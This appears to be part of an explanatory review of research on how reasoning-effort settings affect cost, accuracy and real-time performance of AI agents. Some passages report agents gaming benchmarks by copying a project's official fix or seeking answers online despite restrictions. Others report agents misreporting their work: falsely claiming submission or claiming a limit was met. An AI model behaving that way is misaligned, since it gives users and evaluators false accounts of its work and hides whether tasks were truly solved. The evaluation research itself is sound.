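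### What the extra effort costs

The cost differences are much clearer. Sun and colleagues compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. Going from low to xhigh multiplied GPT-5.6-sol's cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 3.0 on Terminal-Bench.

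Reasoning tokens account for only part of the increase in cost. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call includes the whole history so far. If every call adds the same amount of text, n calls send 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 portions, so twice as many calls means about four times as much input. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. By this formula, its input should grow 3.6 times, and the charge for input rose 3.5 times, from $0.17 to $0.60. The total cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

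For the same reason, "none" can cost more than "low". With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Its input charge rose twelvefold, from 0.2 cents to about 2.5 cents. The model probably replaced some of the reasoning with trial and error. But turning reasoning off didn't always reduce success. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 tasks with reasoning off, as many as at xhigh, and Inkling did better with it off than at any other setting.

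These cost comparisons include only tasks that every setting solved, so extra effort could not have raised the success rate. They measure how much a user overpays on easy tasks. Whether high effort is worth the price for a whole workload also depends on how many additional tasks it solves.

### Looking up an existing fix

In SWE-Bench Pro's original test environment, an agent could read the full history of the software project it was working on, which could include the developers' later fix for the problem. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

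In one task from the Open Library project, GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning off fixed the problem in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh effort, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the official fix, overwrote its own file with it and checked that the file matched the official version exactly. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The table compares each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings before and after this correction.

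| Model | Original: lowest | Original: top | Corrected: lowest | Corrected: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% | 70.5% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% | 65.9% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
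| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised scores by an average of 26 points in the original environment but only 8 points in the corrected one, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit disappeared. With 44 tasks and one run each, the change for any single model is uncertain, and the declines for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 could be due to chance. The scoring also disadvantages high effort, because a run that passes but costs more than $5 counts as a failure.

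Copying an existing fix can be sensible outside a test, but a user with a new bug has no existing fix to copy. Even in the corrected environment, where restrictions blocked every attempt, GPT-5.6-sol tried to find the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh effort and 9.1% at low effort.

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. More checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. On one task that GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort, it reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it didn't.

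### Starting low and retrying at the top

Sun and colleagues propose a simple policy called naïve laddering. The model first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning setting. If the result fails a check, the model starts over at the top setting, and the user pays for both attempts.

They report that this policy matched or beat the top setting's success rate for every model on every test. Their calculation guarantees that result, because they combined existing runs instead of running the policy, and counted a success whenever either the low-effort or the top-effort run succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, the calculated success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 73.0% to 84.3% for Kimi K3.

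The policy was not guaranteed to lower the cost, so the savings are the more informative result. Its median saving across models, compared with always using the top setting, was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the policy cost less for four models and more for the other four.

A rough formula shows when it pays. If an attempt costs L at the low setting and H at the top one, and the low setting solves a share p of the tasks, the policy costs

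L + (1 − p)H

per task on average. This is less than H only when p is greater than L/H. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, L/H is about 0.4 and p is 0.76, which suggests a saving of 36%. The actual saving was 17.4%. The formula assumes that every task costs the same at a given setting, but tasks that fail at low effort are probably harder, and so more expensive to retry.

The comparison also favors laddering, which gets a verifier and a second attempt, while fixed top effort gets one unchecked attempt. Sun and colleagues tested part of this objection on DeepSWE by allowing every policy one retry after a failure. The top setting here is max for GLM-5.2, whose lowest reasoning setting is high, and xhigh for the other models.

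| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

When both policies included a retry, all five models solved more tasks with two attempts at top effort than with laddering. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, solved almost nothing at low effort, so laddering was effectively a single top-effort attempt, and a second top-effort attempt added 13.5 points. Much of laddering's advantage over fixed top effort on the other tests therefore probably comes from the extra attempt.

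Laddering can still be better value. For GPT-5.6-sol, starting at the top setting instead of the low one costs $2.25 more per task and solves an additional 3.1% of tasks, so each additional success costs about $73. The average success under laddering costs about $5. For GPT-5.6-luna, each additional success costs only about 87 cents, so starting at the top may be worth it.

The verifier is harder to replace. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own graders to decide when to retry. On AIME and GPQA, that means checking against the answer key, and someone who has the key doesn't need the model. Software projects often have automatic tests, but a user's tests may miss errors that the grader would catch. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's top-effort retries solved about ten tasks that had failed at low effort. If a user's check had accepted half of those wrong first attempts, the policy would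 have solved about as many tasks as fixed top effort, instead of more.

### The cost of a user's waiting time

The bill leaves out the time a person spends waiting. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost of a task as

API bill + w × N/(3600 × r)

where N is the number of tokens the model generates, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is the value of an hour of the user's time. They set w to $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States. At 100 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens add $2.80.

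On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the bill at xhigh was $1.24, and including about six minutes of waiting brought the full cost to $4.62. Across the agent tests, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the full cost. The table compares the cost of laddering on Terminal-Bench with the cost of always using the top setting, with and without waiting included.

| Model | Change in API bill | Change in full cost |
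|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

For seven of the eight models, the policy looks better when the cost of waiting is included. But the formula assumes that the user does nothing else while the model works, and many people do other things while an agent runs. If the user loses only a tenth of that time, GPT-5.6-sol's six minutes at xhigh are worth 34 cents, and the bill becomes the larger part of the cost. The formula also omits delays that would raise the estimate, such as queueing and the time an agent's commands take to run. The estimate is reasonable for someone who sits and watches, but much too high for someone who leaves the agent to work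 overnight.

### Agents that reason instead of acting

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is one of two earlier papers with a reputation for showing that extra reasoning harms agents. It tested nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, including web browsing, programming and airline customer service. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat the claim. But the results section reports only that higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, without saying how many were lower.

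If effort made no difference and no two scores were equal, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would be expected to come out lower. Ties would add to that number, so 21 is consistent with no overall effect. The comparisons also covered little of the range of effort now available to users. For the three Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, which counts as low in UK AISI's testing tool. Kapoor and colleagues show that a modest amount of reasoning did not reliably help the agents of 2025, but their count doesn't show that it usually hurt them.

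In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) use "overthinking" to mean that an agent relies on its own reasoning instead of getting feedback from the environment. The agent may keep planning without running anything, issue several dependent commands without waiting for the first result, or stop because it concludes from its reasoning alone that the task is finished. Only the first necessarily involves long reasoning.

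In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 records of agents working on software problems and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking. Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. Among reasoning models, each additional point on the scale went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. This correlation does not show that overthinking causes failure, because a weak model may both fail more often and lose track of its environment more often. Claude did not see whether a run had succeeded, but a struggling agent is easy to recognise from its commands.

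Cuadron and colleagues' experiment with effort settings suggests the opposite. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low. It also did not neglect its environment more when it reasoned more, since its average overthinking score was lower at high effort (2.43) than at low (2.77). Cuadron and colleagues describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but their averages give 14%.

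They also generated two low-effort attempts per problem and kept the one with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of problems for $800, while a single high-effort attempt per problem cost $1,400. Here too, the cheaper method had an extra attempt. The score still helped, since picking one of the two at random would have solved about 21%. Letting o1 issue commands through its built-in tool interface produced a bigger gain, raising success at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7%.

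Acting too little remains a problem in some newer models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that had to be answered from files, databases and documents. GPT-5.5 replied without opening any data on 54% of the tasks, although it was told to compute the answer from the data. Across all the models, 7% of the answers given without using a tool were right, compared with 44% of those given after looking at the data.

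More reasoning did not reliably stop GPT-5.5 from answering without inspecting the data. A planner that demanded evidence from specialist agents, with a verifier that could send their work back, was more effective and raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 points from 21%. Forcing a single agent to act before answering closed at most 37% of the gap, because the agent would run one command and then give the answer it already had. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which nearly always inspected the data anyway, the planner and verifier lowered accuracy by an average of 5 points. Sourati and colleagues ran the models at their default settings for the main experiment, so it is better evidence about how to fix the habit than about the general effects of high effort.

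### A large gain in a preregistered test

The best evidence for high effort in agents comes from a narrow scientific task. In Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora's *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), an agent has to measure properties of a material, such as how well it conducts heat. The agent can design four heating experiments and fit the results with a simulator. For each property, it reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

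In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. It can still fit the data almost perfectly while giving the wrong properties, so an agent that stops at a good fit will be confidently wrong. In one practice task, the true conductivity was 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75, and GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72.

A pilot suggested that Opus did much better with more effort. The researchers then wrote down their predictions before running the held-out tasks at other effort settings, so they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards. The table gives results for the tasks with missing physics. If an agent reports its uncertainty accurately, its ranges should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

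| Model | Setting | Ranges containing the truth | Median output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium (default) | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Xhigh | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High (default) | 56% | 2,700 | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Max | 89% | 86,100 | $1.61 |
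| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium (default) | 49% | 7,400 | $0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Max | 90% | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Default | 94% | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 100% | 19,200 | $3.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No thinking (default) | 39% | 8,200 | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thinking on | 45% | 12,200 | $0.39 |

On the main score, Opus did 23 times better at max than at its default setting, with a 95% interval of 16 to 33. This score adds the width of each range, on a logarithmic scale, to 40 times the distance by which the range misses the truth. Because it penalizes wide ranges too, the gain did not come merely from reporting wider ones. Opus identified the missing physics in 35% of runs at its default setting and in 92% at xhigh.

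Most of the improvement came between high and xhigh, where Opus's output grew ninefold. Someone who tried only medium and high would have seen a moderate gain and might have stopped there. The dip at max came mostly from a limit on the total text the agent could read. In 33 of 198 runs, Opus reached the limit and never submitted an answer, though in 16 of those it said it had. With twice the limit, 99% of its ranges contained the truth. Weston and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly worse at max than at its default, but this decline is hard to interpret because 60 of its 66 runs at max hit the same limit.

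More tokens did not help every model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at max, but its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time. Gemma 4 31B wrote ten times as much with thinking on and did not improve. Sonnet 4.5 wrote only about 50% more with thinking on, so its result is weak evidence of what much longer reasoning would do for it.

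The preregistered predictions covered only Opus, and all the tasks concern heat flowing through a sample. Effort may have mattered so much here because the first good-looking answer is a trap, and an agent has to keep questioning it to notice. Other agent tests give a mixed picture:

| Test | Model | Lower setting | Top setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated professional tasks | GPT-5.2 | 54.7% (none) | 82.2% (xhigh) |
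| Simulated professional tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.2% (low) | 73.8% (max) |
| Building financial spreadsheets | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.9 (low) | 90.1 (max) |

The first two rows come from *OccuBench* (2026) and the third, which gives average quality scores, from *MBABench-2.0* (2026). GPT-5.2's large gain includes the step from no reasoning to some. The other two models started with some reasoning and gained only three or four points. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports a designed experiment with 140 valid runs, in which higher effort clearly increased the resources that coding agents used but improved the quality of the models they built on only some measures. The agents often overestimated how good their results were, and higher effort did not correct this.

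### Whether models spend effort where they need it

A high effort setting would waste fewer tokens if the model reasoned briefly on easy tasks and at length only on hard ones. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 125 visual puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots. The model has to click and drag objects on a screen, for example to move a sofa around a corner. People solve 94.1% of the puzzles.

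Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% of the puzzles at its lowest effort setting and 74.4% at its highest. GPT-6 Sol gained 24 points, reaching 52.8%, and GPT-6 Astra gained 16, reaching 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between about 30% and 34% at every setting. Stronger models did not generally use more thinking tokens than weaker ones. At medium effort, Astra averaged 319 thinking tokens per attempt and solved 74.1% of the puzzles. Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, averaged 24,015 and solved 32.0%.

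The models also divided their thinking between easy and hard puzzles very differently. Ding and colleagues ranked the puzzles by how often ten models failed them, then compared how much thinking each model did on the hardest and easiest quarters.

| Model | Thinking on hardest quarter ÷ easiest quarter | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0 | 44.5% |
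| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.9 | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At most 1.07 | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | At most 1.07 | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | At most 1.07 | 30.1% |

Across the ten models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of puzzles solved. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models succeed by thinking longer on the puzzles that need it. The causation could also run the other way. Even the easiest quarter of the puzzles may be difficult for a model that fails 70% of them, so it would be reasonable for that model to think equally long about all of them. A strong model can finish many puzzles quickly, which raises its ratio. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly varied its thinking between easy and hard puzzles, yet it gained more from a higher effort setting than any of the other three models tested.

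Using the most tokens on the hardest tasks isn't necessarily best. Some tasks are too hard for a model at any effort setting, and He et al. found that answer length mattered most on questions a model got right about half the time.

To study how long reasoning fails, Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 label 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models. In 68% of them, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps, and it was often a misreading of the screen. The models questioned the mistaken belief in 89.4% of the attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In one case, a model had to say where a falling block would land. It calculated the right cell but submitted its first guess instead because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

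The models described details that weren't on the screen in 85% of the quarter of attempts with the most thinking, and in 58% of the quarter with the least. This looks like reasoning in defence of an early mistake, but the sample contains only failed attempts. It leaves out any attempt in which a model corrected its mistake and solved the puzzle, so the true rate of correction must be higher than 7.5%.

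Asking the model to choose its own effort setting has not worked well so far. Sun and colleagues showed each model a task and told it to pick the lowest setting that would still solve it. On Terminal-Bench, this gave no consistent advantage over assigning settings at random. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3's choices matched the success of random assignment and cost 3.1% less. A perfect chooser would do much better, but Sun and colleagues worked out its choices from the results of the runs. With one run per setting, it also gets credit for every cheap run that succeeded by luck.

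Most users therefore get the developer's default. Anthropic's default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high for Sonnet 5.5. Weston and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra produced about as much text at its default as at medium. These defaults suit tasks where a short attempt is usually enough. On the heat experiments, Opus at medium was confidently wrong in many cases that it got right at xhigh, which cost eleven times as much. Users can tell little about this risk from the setting names, since Sonnet 5.5 at high wrote fewer tokens than Opus 5.5 at medium. Sun and colleagues want developers to specify what each level controls, including the token budget, the number of steps an agent takes and the way it works.

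## Tasks that keep moving while the model thinks

An AIME problem doesn't change while a model reasons, so the only drawbacks of a slow answer are the expense and the user's wait. In a game, a phone call or a market, events continue in the meantime, and a decision that was right when the model began reasoning can be wrong or useless by the time it finishes. The theory of the value of computation allows for such losses, but most tests of reasoning models can't measure them because the task stays fixed until the model answers.

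### Thirty quick decisions or three careful ones

Suppose that in one minute a fast agent makes 30 decisions and gets 70% of them right, while a slow agent makes 3 and gets 90% right. Each right decision adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts k points. On average, the fast agent scores 21 − 9k and the slow one scores 2.7 − 0.3k, so the fast agent scores higher when k is below about 2.1.

| Cost of a wrong decision (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
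|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 21 | 12 | 3 | −6 | −24 |
| Slow agent | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If one mistake ends the game, the fast agent makes an average of 2.3 right decisions before its first mistake, however long the game could have lasted. The slow agent makes 9 but needs several minutes to do so, and in the first minute the two make almost the same number.

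The calculation also assumes that every decision has the same stakes. If one decision in the minute is worth more than all the others together, getting that one right matters more than making many. There must also be 30 decisions worth making in that minute. If there are only three, the slow agent does better at any value of k.

Finally, the slow agent's accuracy must still be 90% when its decision takes effect, 20 seconds after it started thinking, and in many live tasks it will have fallen by then.

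### Games that move after a set number of tokens

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that keep running while the player thinks. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that disappear after a while, and dies if it runs into an obstacle or its own body. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows a script.

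The researchers measured time in tokens so the results would not depend on the hardware. The game moves one step each time the agent has had time to generate a set number of tokens, from 32,000 (low pressure) to 4,000 (high pressure). If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default. In Freeway and Snake the player keeps going in the same direction, and in Overcooked it stands still.

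The fast agent was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write long reasoning and picked a move at every step. The slow agent was R1, which reasoned for as many steps as it needed and then carried out a plan of several moves. A third system, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 reasoned continuously, and towards the end of each step V3 chose the move based on the current state of the game and whatever R1 had written so far.

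The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, scaled so that 1 is the highest reward any agent obtained.

| Tokens per step | Fast agent | Slow agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow agent scored twice as high as the fast one with 16,000 tokens per step, but less than a third as high with 8,000. At 8,000 tokens per step, the fast agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while the combined system's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

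One game of Snake shows both failures. V3 went for the nearest apple and was trapped three steps later. R1 worked out that this apple was a trap, but it was reasoning about a position from two steps earlier, and the snake had been moving by default in the meantime. In the combined system, V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning and turned towards a safer apple.

Wen and colleagues describe the combined system as consistently better than either model alone, which slightly overstates their results. The slow agent alone beat the pair when it had 32,000 tokens per step. In Snake with 4,000 tokens per step, the fast agent scored 0.48 alone and the pair scored 0.42. They also tried a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both roles on hard games. At 4,000 tokens per step, the fast version averaged 0.42 alone and 0.39 with the slow version's help.

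Running two models takes more computation than running one, but the extra computation accounts for little of the pair's advantage. In a test with limited throughput, the pair scored 0.72 on Freeway, 0.58 on Snake and 0.85 on Overcooked. Its scores on Freeway and Overcooked were much higher than those of either model alone.

Cutting a reasoning model short did not make it a good fast agent. When the researchers used budget forcing to stop R1 at 4,000 tokens, it averaged 0.01 because it usually hadn't chosen a move by then. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, reasoning helped because more of it fitted into the time available, and R1 scored 0.66 on medium-difficulty Overcooked, compared with 0.37 for V3.

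These games are much slower than "real time" suggests. DeepSeek's service generated about 21 tokens a second, so 8,000 tokens took more than six minutes. When the researchers repeated the experiment using an actual clock and allowing one move every six minutes, the combined system again came first in all three games.

### Training a model under time pressure

R1 learned to reason on problems that don't change while it thinks, so its failure under time pressure may come from its training rather than from reasoning itself. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. The time limit was far tighter, with the game advancing one step every 50 to 400 tokens.

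They trained one version of the model on games that paused while it reasoned, and another to answer with a move and no reasoning. They trained a third with budget forcing, which made it choose a move within every step. In their own method, the game keeps moving during training, and new observations enter the model's text while it is still reasoning. Each step initially lasts 1,600 tokens, and the steps gradually get shorter.

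At 50 tokens per step, the version trained without a clock lost at least 97% of the reward it had earned at 400. The version trained with budget forcing lost 43% on familiar tasks, and the researchers' own version lost 18%. At every speed they tested, both versions trained to reason under the clock matched or beat the one that never reasoned.

The next table separates late moves from bad ones in a Frogger task that the models had not seen in training. The frog has to cross the road and come back.

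| Trained | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Hit while not acting, 50 tokens | Made a fatal move, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a clock | 49.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With budget forcing | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| With a moving game | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The version trained without a clock made no fatal moves at 50 tokens because a car always hit it before it could make one. Budget forcing prevented late moves but caused bad ones. The third version could think for several steps at a difficult moment and very little at an easy one, which a fixed limit per step doesn't allow.

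Schneider and colleagues found that a single model can learn when to stop reasoning. This changes what to conclude from Wen and colleagues' games, which suggested that a reasoning model can't keep up alone and needs a faster partner. Most of the improvement came from the simplest change, practising in a game that kept moving. In Snake at 50 tokens per step, this raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55, and the other two parts of the method brought it to 0.85.

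The evidence comes from one model with 4 billion weights and two simple games on small grids. The unfamiliar tasks were variants of the same games, so we don't know whether the skill carries over to anything else. AgileThinker did badly in this study, but the researchers built it on the version trained without a clock and did not try a pair of models trained under time pressure. Their conclusion that reasoning is always useful can only hold for the speeds they tested, because an agent that had to move every five tokens would have almost no room to reason.

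### When the opponent is thinking too

In these games the clock is the same whoever plays. Against another model, an agent's result also depends on how fast its opponent is.

In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models fight each other in a war game on a map of hexagons. Both sides start with identical units and see only part of the map. Each model can think without a time limit in the turn-based version, but in the real-time version the battle continues while it thinks.

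Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B comes in a reasoning version, called Thinking, and a version without long reasoning, called Instruct. Instruct had the higher rating in real time, 1,157 to 972, but Thinking led 1,006 to 877 when the task was turn-based.

These ratings are a modified form of Elo, the system used in chess. They give extra credit for quick wins and for units that survive, so speed can count twice. The table shows the gaps in standard Elo, with the win rate each gap would imply if the two versions played each other.

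| Model | Turn-based | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Thinking ahead by 85 (62% wins) | Instruct ahead by 124 (67% wins) |
| Kimi K2 | Thinking ahead by 269 (82% wins) | Instruct ahead by 43 (56% wins) |

The order reverses for both models, though the real-time advantage of not reasoning is smaller than the headline figure.

The number of commands helps explain the reversal. Qwen's Instruct version issued 492 commands per game, while its Thinking version issued 95. About 31% of Instruct's commands contained errors, compared with 19% of Thinking's, so Instruct still issued roughly 340 valid commands per game to Thinking's 77. As in the example of 30 decisions against 3, Instruct won by acting much more often, despite being less accurate.

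Speed depends on more than reasoning. GLM-4.6 came first in real time, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the optimised hardware it ran on. Kimi K2 Thinking had a perfect win rate in the turn-based version but came 17th of 18 in real time, and its Instruct version did only slightly better, at 15th. The ratings therefore apply to the models as particular providers served them at the time.

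In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the speed of models without changing the length of their reasoning. They used models of different sizes and stored the weights with more or fewer bits. Smaller models and those stored with fewer bits are faster but less accurate. In the fighting game Street Fighter, agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. But as the models got faster, the win rate rose and then fell, because the fastest models played too badly.

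Their other test simulates high-frequency trading, and accuracy mattered more there. But speed was certain to help, because the simulated exchange ranks agents by response time and gives the fastest the best price. The researchers note that milliseconds can be decisive in real trading, while their agents see the market once a second. The study supports the point that the best balance of speed and quality depends on the task, but it doesn't measure how much a long chain of thought hurts a trader's results.

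In a contest, a model can also benefit from a real-time setting without playing any better. *ROAR* (2026) tested models in a multiplayer shooting game. Every model's average score fell in real time, but two small models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, held or slightly raised their scores in the competitive levels, probably because the delay hurt their opponents more.

### Right answers that expire

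Language models also make live decisions outside games. For example, a call centre that takes card payments has to stop recording while the customer reads out the card number. If a model makes the right decision too late, part of the number is recorded. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) contains eight scenarios of this kind, covering phone support, an assembly station, software debugging and voice control of a presentation. It scores each model by the share of time its latest decision was correct.

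If a model is always right but takes L seconds to respond, it loses about L seconds every time the right decision changes. At the standard pace, each scenario lasts two minutes and has about 23 stretches, each with its own right decision. A model with a one-second delay therefore loses about 23 of the 120 seconds, or 19% of the time. The table shows accuracy without the clock alongside the live score, which averages over slower and faster versions of the scenarios.

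| Model and effort setting | Accuracy without a clock | Share of time correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, low | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra, low | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Terra, none | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Luna, low | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Luna, none | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Astra, Terra and Luna are OpenAI models. Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text, and it responds in about a quarter of a second. Jev made the wrong choice far more often than Astra, but it was correct for a larger share of the time.

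Turning reasoning off helped Terra slightly, though the difference could be chance, and hurt Luna badly. Speed helps only if the model can still make the decision without reasoning. In the debugging scenarios, which required more judgement, Jev did worse than every OpenAI setting except Luna with reasoning off.

Lin and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves and chose how often the right decision changes. They recorded each model's response times once and then calculated the results at other speeds, assuming the response times would stay the same. In an application where the right decision changes only once a minute, Astra's delay would matter little.

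### Using slow reasoning to help a fast model

A slow model can still be useful if something faster acts in the meantime. Lin and Wang tried pairs in which a fast model answers first and a slower one corrects it. The best pair, Perplexity Decider corrected by Astra at low effort, was right 69.5% of the time, more often than any single model. Correction worked only when the fast model was fairly good.

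*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, with the game either paused or running while the model responded. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response at medium effort. When the games paused for it, it beat Jev in five of the six. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Jev averaged 13.51. A slow model can also do its thinking before the game starts.

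The researchers then had Sol teach Jev. After each round of play, Sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. In Mario, for example, an instruction might be to release the jump button before jumping again. The researchers adopted new instructions for a game only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. During play, Jev acted alone. After two rounds, the researchers also gave the instructions to other models.

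| Model | Seconds per response | Score without instructions | Score with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 | 12.22 | 25.05 |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.51 | 24.19 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.62 | 20.43 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 5.95 | 7.30 |

Jev improved in all six games. The teaching cost $24.39, about as much as having Sol play 48 tasks itself, and Jev can reuse the instructions in every later game. StartLux 4B's gain looks even larger, but about four fifths of it comes from one obstacle-avoidance game, where its score rose from 2 to 65.

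The improvement depended on practice. In a one-round comparison, instructions that Sol wrote only from records of Jev's failures left the average at 13.08. Testing other moves and then checking that Jev could carry them out in time raised it to 19.35.

Without instructions, the fastest model did not score highest. StartLux 27B took three times as long per response as one of the smaller models but scored more than twice as much. In these games, better judgement seems to be worth a small delay once a model answers within a second or so. The comparison with Sol is less informative than it looks because Pan and colleagues tested Sol only at medium effort, and it might have responded much sooner at a lower setting.

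Their method also requires a game that the teacher can pause and replay. A company can't rerun last week's phone call to see whether a different reply would have worked unless it builds a good simulation.

A slow model can also write a program that acts without any model. *Program Distillation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this removes the conflict between speed and quality. The experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that whether it does depends on the game. At 8,000 tokens per step, programs written by R1 scored 0.70 on Freeway, while V3 choosing its own moves scored 0.29. On Snake, the programs scored 0.18 and V3 scored 0.48. A short program can solve Freeway completely by searching through possible crossings, while the programs for Snake looked only a few moves ahead.

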